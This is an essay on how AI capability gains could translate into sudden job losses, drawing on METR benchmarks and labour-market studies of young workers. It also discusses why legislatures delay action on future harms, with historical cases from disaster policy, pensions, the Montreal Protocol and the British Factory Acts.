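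Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about 4.9 hours, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. A year later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's results with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

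An agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is much shorter than its 50% horizon. Mertens and colleagues fitted their own type of curve to METR's earlier data and found that success falls four times as steeply with task length as it does in their survey, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of successes divided by failures). When a task is ten times as long, a 60% success rate drops to about 34% on METR's tasks, compared with 53% in the survey. On METR's slope, an agent with a 50% horizon of a 40-hour week has an 80% horizon of about two hours.

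Mertens and colleagues checked several possible reasons for the difference. METR's set includes tasks that take only seconds, but the slope hardly changed when they left out the shortest ones. Raters may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Combining many models in one curve could also flatten it, but the curves for single models were mostly no steeper.

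They think the kind of task matters more. A program with one subtle bug fails METR's automatic test, while a manager may accept a staffing plan with one weak paragraph. If they are right, the steeper curve is the better guide for work that a single error can spoil, and the flatter curve is the better guide for work that tolerates flaws.

However, METR notes that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it. In the November update, METR gave models the open-ended task of designing new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

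The exact horizons are also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that this changed doubling times by less than 10%, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, and that difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal steps on METR's chart need not mean equal gains in ability.

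### From half right to unsupervised

A firm deciding whether to drop its human checker needs to know how soon AI will do one kind of task reliably enough. The slope and the pace together give a rough answer. In the MIT survey, success on tasks of a given length rose from 60% to 70% in about 15 months, so the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grew about 1.4-fold a year. METR's horizon grows about tenfold a year, which, given the slope above, means the odds of success at a fixed task length grow about 2.9-fold a year. The table shows how long AI would take to get from 50% success to higher rates if the odds grew at these speeds.

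| Success rate | Years after 50%, if the odds grow 1.4-fold a year (office tasks) | Years after 50%, if the odds grow 2.9-fold a year (software tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 6 | 2.0 |
| 98% | 11 | 3.6 |
| 99.9% | 20 | 6.4 |

These are extrapolations, and they are least certain at the highest success rates. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But it expects the trend at high success rates to resemble the trend at 50% and 80%.

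Even so, the table shows how adoption could be sudden when capability improves smoothly. The firm in the earlier example dropped its checker once AI got about 98% of jobs right. At the pace of the office tasks, AI reaches that rate eleven years after it reaches 50%. For most of that time, the firm uses AI and still employs someone to check it. A 90% success rate, which Mertens and colleagues project for many tasks by 2030, would still be too low for this firm to drop its checker.

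Another firm, whose mistakes cost more, might wait for 99.9%. At the slower pace, it would drop its checker about nine years after the first firm, but at the faster pace the gap would be less than three years. Mertens and colleagues conclude that governments still have several years to build institutions that can respond. That is a reasonable claim about what AI will be able to do, but it does not imply that employers will cut jobs gradually over the same years.

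Their survey leaves out several things that matter for the second claim. A score of 3 counts as a failure whether the answer is merely useless or would have lost the firm a client, so the ratings cannot show where any firm's threshold lies. The survey also excludes work that involves opening files, using software or going back and forth with colleagues, and jobs that chain several assignments together, in which errors would accumulate.

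The newest model in the survey dates from August 2025. Mertens and colleagues describe their projections as an upper bound, because computing power may become too expensive to keep scaling up. So far METR's trend has not slowed. The odds of success on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on whole freelance projects, rose about 27-fold in thirteen months, partly because of better supporting software. The table's slower column may therefore be too slow for current models.

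### Consistency from one run to the next

A success rate of 50% means something between an even chance at every job and certain success at half of the jobs with certain failure at the rest. When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

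*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reliability separately from accuracy. The researchers tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the agents' tools fail.

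One of their twelve measures is the consistency of outcomes. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, it scores

*(2p − 1)²*

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its user knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36.

Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably. Overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They still performed well when a tool broke, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to attempt a task.

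The results on confidence matter most for sudden adoption. Newer models' confidence matched their overall success rate more closely. It was not reliably better at indicating which answers were wrong, and on the general tasks it had become worse at this for some of the latest models. If a model's confidence could indicate this well, a firm would need people to check only the low-confidence answers. Many checkers could then lose their work even if the success rates that most tests report did not rise.

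Rabanser and colleagues also argue that an agent which succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the others may be a useful assistant but not an acceptable autonomous system. Their evidence comes from only two tests, with one set of supporting software for each, and other software might make the same models more dependable. Still, the evidence suggests that a firm should not infer from a rising success rate that it will soon be able to stop checking the agent's work.

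### Young workers in exposed occupations

If most firms are still between the two thresholds, changes in employment should be modest and occur mainly where AI already does part of the work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same set of firms, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with or take over.

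Job loss was not widespread in the sample. Employment grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

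The gap has widened steadily, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. It comes from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations, not from young people in those occupations leaving or losing their jobs more often than before. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with tasks they still do themselves.

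Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, before any adjustment, employment of young workers grew 18 points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused this gap. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, so a bad market for young graduates could look like an effect of AI. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points. With further controls, it was 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Education may be the real explanation, or AI may affect graduates because it is good at what they learned from books.

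The timing is also disputed. According to a review for Brookings, Iscenko and Millet found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, which is early for an effect of generative AI. Interest rates rose sharply that year and might have hurt the same occupations. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues answered that interest rates don't explain well why the fall was concentrated among entry-level workers. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked, which supports their argument.

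### Unemployment and the mix of jobs

Studies that use the government's monthly household survey find smaller effects or none. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, built a measure of exposure to AI based on the tasks people use the company's model, Claude, for at work. It gives more weight to tasks they hand over entirely. By this measure, AI use was far below its potential. A language model could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33%.

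They compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% with no exposure, and found that the gap had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. Young workers did become 14% less likely to start jobs in exposed occupations, though this drop was only just statistically significant. Their unemployment did not rise, possibly because some stayed in their old jobs or went back to education. The survey also records no previous occupation for many people who have never had a job, so this method would miss them.

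Massenkoff and McCrory also estimated how large a rise in unemployment they could detect. The smallest is about one percentage point among the most exposed quarter of workers, or about 400,000 people in a labour force of around 170 million. A doubling from 3% to 6% in that group would be plain. National unemployment roughly doubled in the recession of 2007 to 2009. Their result is good evidence that no large wave of job loss had happened by early 2026, but much weaker evidence that there had been no losses.

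Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale examined whether the mix of occupations was changing unusually fast. If AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. In an article for Brookings, they reported broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. This measure would catch a large reorganisation of the economy, but it is less suited to detecting the pattern in the payroll data, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of that sample and large changes among them hardly move the total.

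Researchers disagree most about recent graduates. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, put their unemployment at 5.6% in early 2026 and called their job market the most challenging in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work and AI was in wide use. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump from earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

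Separating hiring from unemployment resolves some of the disagreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found that the rates at which workers found and switched jobs fell more for those with high exposure to AI than for others. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and concluded that it had raised total unemployment only slightly.

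Fairlie and Wu's result is harder to reconcile with the payroll data, since graduates whom nobody hires should eventually appear somewhere in the data. Some may have taken jobs in less exposed occupations, where employment of young people grew. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is larger in their sample, which contains few very small firms, than in national surveys. The effect on young workers is probably real, but it may be smaller than 19% nationally, and AI may account for only part of it.

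### Code written and software released

Programmers use AI more than almost anyone, so their work is a useful test of how much gains on single tasks increase final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, cited above, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%.

Releases may lag because people have to review and test the code first, in which case output could rise quickly once AI can do those steps too. But they may also lag because much of the extra code is not worth releasing, or because customers don't want that many more programs, and then better AI reviewers would change little. The two numbers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but they do show that the amount of work people do with AI is a poor measure of its economic effect.

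### Automation in recessions

Earlier technologies also improved fairly steadily, but the job losses associated with them in the United States were not steady. *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, 2020) studied routine occupations such as clerical work and machine operation, which have shrunk since the 1980s as computers and machines took over their tasks. It found that essentially all of the employment loss in these occupations happened in economic downturns. The jobs did not return in the recoveries, which is why total employment recovered so slowly after the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2009.

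*Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), by Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn, compares online job advertisements in American cities hit hard by the recession of 2007 to 2009 with those in cities hit less hard. Employers in the hard-hit cities raised their skill requirements more, especially for routine office jobs, and the difference lasted until at least the end of 2015. Investment in equipment rose along with the requirements. This is what one would expect if the recession had pushed firms to reorganise around existing technology.

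The pattern may be peculiar to the United States. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), examined 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. Outside the United States, employment recovered no more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, even in industries with more routine tasks or more exposure to robots. Part of the reason may be that American employers can generally dismiss people more easily than European employers can. Recessions also destroy some routine jobs for reasons unrelated to technology, so the timing of the losses alone does not prove that machines replaced the workers.

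Still, for American legislators these studies are the best historical support for a sudden arrival. They describe how job loss could arrive suddenly without a jump in capability or a new product. They also limit what anyone can learn from the studies of AI so far, because almost all of the data on generative AI come from years when the economy was growing. If American firms mostly act on new technology in downturns, the effects would be small in good years whether or not large job losses would follow in a downturn.

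### Telling a late jump from a small effect

Hiring of young people is slow, unemployment is low, and the amount of code written has grown far more than the number of software releases. All of this could be seen before a large wave of job loss, but also if AI never has more than a modest effect. Some other observations would fit one of these outcomes much better than the other.

The most direct evidence is how much time people spend checking AI's work. Before a late jump in job loss, AI would make fewer and fewer mistakes in real use while firms still paid people to check it. If AI is going to have a small effect on jobs, its mistakes should level off at a rate that firms cannot tolerate, or firms should keep their people even after mistakes have become rare. Few firms publish how often their AI makes mistakes or how much time people spend checking it. Surveys that ask only whether a firm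 uses AI cannot distinguish a late jump from a small effect, because a firm can use AI for everything and still employ all its checkers.

Work in which mistakes do little harm should cross the threshold first, so it provides an early test. If AI wrote product descriptions with very few errors for two years and retailers still employed as many people to write and check them, that would be strong evidence against the threshold argument, at least for this type of work. If employment instead held steady for years and then collapsed within a few months, structural engineers would have reason to worry about a similar collapse in their own field, even if they were still checking every calculation at the time.

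A rise in dismissals among experienced workers in exposed occupations would also be informative, since slow hiring is the mildest form of displacement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of such a rise in the payroll data, but they cite suggestive evidence from Hyman and colleagues (2026) of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. If software releases began to catch up with the growth in code, that would suggest that AI was completing the steps that used to need people.

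The next recession would provide the clearest evidence. If occupations exposed to AI lost no more jobs than others, or regained them in the recovery, the case for a late, sudden rise in job losses would be much weaker. If they lost far more jobs and did not regain them, the case would be hard to dispute, but by then the workers would already be unemployed.

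## Why legislatures put off harms that have not arrived

Legislators often act only after a harm has occurred, even when it is much easier to predict than AI job loss. Floods and hurricanes return to the same places, and engineers know how to limit the damage. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and only $195 million on preparing for disasters.

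### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters give politicians a reason to spend this way. They matched federal disaster spending in about 3,000 US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The spending covered both relief after a disaster, such as compensating farmers for lost crops, and preparedness work in advance, such as flood control. The researchers gave each county its own baseline, since some are always stormier or more loyal to one party than others, and allowed for the national swing in each election.

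When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. That is roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect.

It did have an effect on damage. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged only $670 million, so each dollar prevented

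*(0.00105 × $47 billion) ÷ (0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37*

of damage in a single cycle. Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15 once they counted later cycles, assuming 4% interest and projects that lose 6% of their value a year. This is an average. If the government does the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will prevent less, but even a third of the estimated return would justify spending more.

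The data do not give strong support to the obvious explanation, that voters are impatient. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than other preparedness projects. Relief won votes when it was paid to individuals, but not when it was spent on shared purposes such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so we can't tell from these data whether voters would reward prevention if they were paid directly.

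Most voters say they prefer prevention to relief when asked directly. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults in which 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the opposite. The preference held after respondents read arguments for relief, and a majority favored prevention even among people who distrust the government. Ballot measures to fund prevention also passed as often as other ballot measures.

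Both findings can be right. A voter may want better levees but never learn which politician paid for them, because a prevented flood doesn't make the news. Gilens and colleagues suspect something like this. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief from the 2035 Initiative, a climate policy group, describes research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that legislators underestimate the public's interest in preparedness.

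A payment to workers who lose their jobs to AI resembles relief that wins votes, because it goes to individuals who know they have received it. But nobody receives it until the job losses come. If the first payments go out in 2032, a senator who voted for them in 2027 may have retired, and somebody else will take the credit. This is a reason to expect the benefit to be popular once it exists but hard to pass beforehand.

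### Costs now and benefits later

Governments do sometimes accept a loss now for a larger gain later. *Governing for the Long Term* (Jacobs, 2011) examines why through the history of pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. Pensions suit the question because a government can either pay them out of each year's taxes or charge workers more now to build up a fund.

Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*, summarises the three conditions under which, on this account, governments are most likely to invest:

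- Politicians are fairly safe from losing office over it.
- Political leaders agree that the policy will pay off in the long run and is unlikely to fail.
- Well-organised groups that would bear the cost find the investment attractive enough, given what else they could get.

The last condition matters because an organised group can often shift a cost onto others, which serves its members better than paying now and benefiting in twenty years.

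Canada's pension reform shows how much agreement about a future problem can help legislatures act early. In the mid-1990s, government actuaries projected that the national pension fund would run out within about two decades. In 1997 the federal government and most provinces agreed to raise contributions from just under 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003, and to invest the money. Politicians argued about who should pay, but they had little reason to doubt that the costs would come, since everyone who would retire by 2030 was already alive.

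No actuary can produce a comparable figure for AI. The alarmed, the patient and the excited disagree about whether mass displacement will happen at all, so a law that spends money now fails the second condition whatever its details. It also does badly on the other two, because members of the House of Representatives face voters every two years and the employers who would pay a new tax know what it would cost them.

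*Why do citizens discount the future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) reports a survey experiment in which people valued a policy's benefits less when they came later. They did so mainly because they doubted that the policy would work as described over a long period and that future politicians would keep the commitment, rather than because they were impatient. If that is right, a legislature could win support for early action by making its promises harder to break, even if voters become no more patient.

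### When nobody knows who will lose

Some reforms fail even though most people would gain from them and everybody knows it. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) explain how in *Resistance to Reform*. Suppose 100 people vote on a reform that will make one industry grow and another shrink. Forty already work in the growing industry. The other 60 work in the shrinking one, but 20 of them will move to the growing one and do well. Each of the 60 winners gains 20 units, and each of the 40 losers loses 20.

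If people knew their own futures, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40. But the 60 people in the shrinking industry can't tell which of them will be the lucky 20. Each faces an average result of

*(20 × 20 − 40 × 20) ÷ 60 ≈ −6.7*

so all 60 vote against it. They do not have to be fearful or badly informed. They only have to be unsure which of them will gain.

Uncertainty about who will lose from a reform can lead voters to reject a good one or to pass one that most of them later regret. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that voters who pass a bad reform find out who lost and can repeal it, while those who reject a good one learn nothing that would change their minds. Over many votes, this favours leaving things as they are. Fernandez and Rodrik offer this as an explanation for why businesses in South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed opening the economy to trade and then became its firmest defenders.

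The bias may be weaker than this suggests. A 2004 comment on the paper, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, points out that a reform gives people a reason to move into the work it favours. Those who move will then vote to keep it, including some who would have opposed it had they known the outcome in advance.

Many proposals on AI could run into this problem. A tax on using AI in place of staff would save some jobs and eliminate others, perhaps at firms that lose business to foreign competitors. Most workers could not tell in advance which group they would be in.

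#### Insurance before and after the losses

Uncertainty can also make a law easier to pass if the law insures people against a loss that may come anyway. Suppose 100 workers each earn 100 a year and have a 30% chance of losing 50 a year to AI. Paying 50 to each of the 30 who lose income would cost 1,500, or 15 per worker, which is a fair price because it equals each worker's average loss.

Someone who cared only about averages would be indifferent to this insurance. Most people would rather avoid a large loss. If a worker's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, a standard assumption in economics, facing the risk is as good as having a certain income of

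*100^0.7 × 50^0.3 ≈ 81*

With the insurance, each worker has a certain 85. All 100 should vote for it.

Now suppose the legislature waits until the 30 have lost their income. Paying them 50 each would require about 21 from each of the other 70, who would get nothing in return. If people vote only for their own interest, the law fails by 70 votes to 30. The total loss and the cost of covering it are the same as before, and the only difference is that people now know who needs the money.

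Support for protecting workers could collapse well before the first dismissal. Suppose a ranking of occupations by exposure to AI correctly convinces 60 of 100 workers that they are safe, so all 30 job losses will fall on the other 40. The 60 would still pay 15 each for protection they don't need, and they can outvote the rest. Better forecasts would help a legislature direct money to the right people, but they could also leave it without a majority in favor of spending that money.

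Even a law passed early could later be repealed or weakened. Fernandez and Rodrik warn that a majority that gains from a reform may go back on its promise to compensate the losers. The 70 lucky workers would be tempted to do the same, and legislatures have undone automatic laws before, in whole or in part. Collecting the 15 in advance would help a little, because the lucky workers would already have paid.

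#### Sympathy for known losers

The example may be too pessimistic about what happens once the losers are known, partly because it leaves out sympathy. The economist Anne Krueger, cited by Fernandez and Rodrik, suggested that the public cares more about people who lose from a policy when it knows who they are. A laid-off paralegal on the evening news may move voters more than a 30% risk does.

Known losers can also organise. Each of the 30 has 50 at stake, while each of the 70 would save only 21 by defeating them. The difference is far larger in a bigger electorate. If 1,000 taxpayers share the cost of 1,500, each pays 1.50, which is hardly enough to justify writing to a member of Congress.

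Congress has extended unemployment benefits in one recession after another, even though the unemployed were a minority and others had to pay. But in a recession many people who still have jobs are afraid of losing them, so they have a selfish reason to support the extension as well as a generous one. AI job loss might not frighten nurses or electricians in the same way, and if it is widespread among office workers, the cost per taxpayer will be high. Congress seems quite likely to help a few thousand displaced translators after they lose their work, but it is much less certain to help several million office workers when the people paying feel safe. An agreement made beforehand would be worth the most in the second case.

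### Waiting for a shock

Political scientists use the term **focusing event** for a sudden, visible harm that draws attention to a problem and creates a short period in which new law can pass. John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the top of the agenda in Washington, called this period a policy window. Many people who work on AI policy expect one to open.

Hurricane Katrina created an opportunity to fund flood control in California, a state the storm never reached. In January 2005, experts called the flood defences of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but their warnings had little effect. Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In November 2006, as Healy and Malhotra recount, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure won 67% of the vote in Los Angeles County, which would see little direct benefit.

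Even in New Orleans, public attention to flood protection did not last. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The surveys asked slightly different questions, which probably exaggerates the drop but hardly explains all of it.

People who live through a disaster do not necessarily learn to prepare for the next one. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. People affected by a disaster did not favour preparedness more than others did. Telling people what a flood dam would cost and how much damage it would prevent did change support for building one. A wave of dismissals might therefore make AI job loss urgent without persuading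 anyone of a particular remedy.

#### Leicht's case against relying on a wake-up call

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues against relying on a shock to prompt legislation, first because the shock may never come. Job loss could consist of slightly fewer openings for each graduating class and slightly less freelance work each year, without ever being sudden enough to make headlines. The slow fall in young people's employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll data looks a lot like this. If many jobs instead disappear suddenly, the loss will make headlines, but legislatures will only then begin the slow process of responding.

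People may also not recognise the shock when it comes. Leicht makes this point about cyberattacks and pandemics, where investigators may take months or years to establish that AI played a part. Likewise, if firms reorganise around AI during a recession, Congress will blame the recession for the job losses and may respond with temporary benefits, which make sense only if the old jobs are coming back.

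Finally, the shock may lead to the wrong law. France responded to the rise of Nazi Germany by finishing the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Leicht thinks the first big AI scandal could easily be about something other than job loss, such as a faked video that panics the stock market, and that parties will have fixed their positions by the time a more important harm arrives. Leicht also expects that when job loss becomes the issue, unions and employers will dominate the debate and people who have spent years studying AI will have little say. This worries me less than it does Leicht, because unions and employers know a good deal about how unemployment insurance works, which is useful if the task is to get money to people quickly.

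In a second essay, *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht argues that politics may get worse once disruption begins. Losing a large share of white-collar jobs would hurt people in every region, many of them well-off and politically active. Their anger could lead to a crackdown on AI, or to social programmes that the country can't afford for long.

Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that early warnings may also lose credibility. Leicht expects the sequence that Tawil considers possible, with perhaps five years of ordinary automation before mass displacement. During those years, anyone who warned of mass displacement will look wrong, and legislators will have stopped listening by about the time they need to listen. Leicht's remedies include collecting much better data on automation and dealing properly with the milder disruption, so that the later debate is calmer.

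These are forecasts about politics, and the historical record does not entirely support Leicht. Congress created unemployment insurance in the middle of the Depression, in 1935, and the programme still exists, so laws made in desperate times are not always bad. But that was almost six years after the crash of 1929, and few of the people who lost their jobs in the first wave got any help from it. When a shock creates a chance to legislate, the proposals that succeed also tend to be ones somebody has already written, so even a legislature that means to wait for a shock has a reason to draft its bill now.

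### Bargaining power after displacement

Displacement could change who can get a law passed. Politicians and employers have often made concessions to stop workers from withholding their labour. Leicht points out that people whose work has lost its economic value lose this political leverage along with their income. For example, if AI can prepare court filings without help, a strike by paralegals would not delay them.

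Workers' leverage may grow before firms stop needing them, as the remaining worker's pay can in Gans and Goldfarb's model. The person who checks an AI's work could hold up a whole firm's output by staying at home. If the threshold argument is right, this person has the most leverage shortly before the firm stops checking and almost none afterwards. Workers would do better to bargain for protection while their position looks secure, but that is when they are least likely to feel they need it.

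Displaced workers would still have their votes, and former lawyers and programmers may be better at lobbying than most people who lose their jobs. But they would face richer opponents. Money that firms used to pay in wages would go partly to the companies that sell AI and partly to the firms that use it, and both could spend some of it to resist a tax. Some companies may not resist, though. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned about job loss more loudly than most politicians, and a company might accept a tax to head off something harsher, such as a ban.

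The insurance example also applies to companies. An AI company that does not know whether it will end up dominant or bankrupt gives up little by agreeing to a high tax on very large future profits. Once a company is making those profits, it knows it will pay the tax and has more reason to oppose it. I know of no study that tests any of this for AI, and passing a law could become easier or harder over time. But opposition may be stronger later, which is a reason not to assume that a law that fails today can pass when people need it.

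### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have sometimes acted before most of the harm arrived. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs before the end of the century. Most of the skin cancers they hoped to prevent were still decades away.

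The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 did have a focusing event. In 1985, British scientists reported that a hole in the ozone layer was opening over Antarctica every spring. But when the countries signed, researchers had not yet firmly established that CFCs were the cause.

Jacobs's conditions fit the case rather well. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits would greatly exceed the costs. Only a few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It was well placed to sell substitutes, and it preferred one rule for everybody to an American rule that didn't apply to its foreign competitors. Voters hardly noticed the cost, since they could still buy deodorant and refrigerators. The US Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0.

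Lawmakers have few of these advantages with AI job loss. There is no agreed estimate of the damage, and AI companies have no harmless substitute to sell. Paying millions of workers would also cost taxpayers far more than replacing the propellant in their spray cans.

The negotiators' approach to uncertainty is easier to copy. They started with a 50 percent cut in CFCs, scheduled regular scientific reviews, and let members tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. This allowed countries that would have refused a total ban in 1987 to sign a treaty that could later become one. By 1990 the evidence against CFCs was much stronger, and the members agreed to phase them out completely by 2000.

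## How law followed earlier technological shocks

Governments acted on CFCs decades before most of the harm. Laws on new technologies have usually come later, and the first ones have often done little. Part of the delay occurs because a technology can work for decades before it changes many people's lives, so at first there is little to legislate about. Factory electrification is the best-known example.

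### Electric power in American factories

The economic historian Paul David dated the start of the electrical age to the light bulb of 1879 and the first central power stations, in New York and London, in 1881. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Motors and electric lighting did not reach the halfway mark until the 1920s, according to Faster, Please!'s *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) puts electricity's share of manufacturing power at 80% by 1930.

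A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Many owners who switched to electricity put a big motor where the engine had been. They gained little, because the machines still had to stand where the belts could reach them. Owners gained more by giving each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and stop one without stopping the others. But this usually required a new building, and the economic historian Paul David blamed the delay in adopting it mainly on the cost of replacing old factories that still worked.

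The new layouts also let workers make more decisions, so firms had to train them and change their contracts. History News Network reports that the First World War pushed firms to do this, because it led to immigration controls that cut off cheap, untrained labour.

Manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s, or over 60% in a decade, and growth sped up in almost every branch of industry. Yet in 1900, after two decades of electric power, someone could reasonably have concluded that it would never matter much to factories.

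*Gains from factory electrification* finds that in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, average wages rose in factories that adopted electricity, but skilled workers gained more than others and labour's share of income fell. Nationwide, factories employed about as many people in 1929 as in 1919, although they produced far more. Congress passed no law for workers displaced by electric motors, and it isn't obvious that it needed one. The case supports the idea of a long calm followed by rapid change, but that change did not bring mass unemployment in the 1920s.

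### Children in British cotton mills

In the British cotton industry, the harm appeared soon after the machines did. The economist Carolyn Tuttle dates the first rural textile mills to 1769. These mills needed fast rivers, often far from any town, so owners short of workers used pauper apprentices, children from orphanages and workhouses who received food, clothing and lodging but no wages. By about 1784, these apprentices made up a third of the workers in country mills. By 1800, about 20,000 of them worked in cotton mills, according to UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*.

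Parliament passed its first factory law, the Health and Morals of Apprentices Act, in 1802. The act required magistrates to appoint two unpaid visitors a year to inspect the mills in their area. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, magistrates gradually stopped appointing visitors, and those who remained rarely reported. Fewer and fewer owners registered their mills, though the act required it. Sir Robert Peel, the act's chief promoter, was one of the few who still did. A House of Lords committee documented all this in 1819. That year Parliament banned children under nine from cotton mills and limited older children to twelve hours a day, but provided no inspectors.

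UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1833* provided only four inspectors for the whole United Kingdom, but they were salaried and could enter a mill whenever it was running, question people under oath and make binding rules. The act states that owners had evaded the earlier laws partly because nobody had the specific job of enforcing them. It also scheduled extensions of its nine-hour limit on children's daily work, which covered those under 11 after six months, those under 12 after eighteen months and those under 13 after thirty, without another vote.

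A reform movement had campaigned for such a law, and the government based its bill on a royal commission's report. The Peel Web notes that manufacturers who gave evidence to the commission suggested having inspectors. They may have wanted to stop less scrupulous rivals from undercutting them, much as DuPont later preferred one rule on CFCs for everybody.

The inspectors began to enforce the act only after a factory census in 1835, according to Clark Nardinelli's *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980). In their returns, children under 13 made up 13.4% of cotton workers that year and 4.7% in 1838. The timing suggests that enforcement caused the fall, but the figures probably exaggerate its size. England did not register births nationally until 1837, so surgeons certified children's ages by appearance and must have recorded some eleven-year-olds as thirteen.

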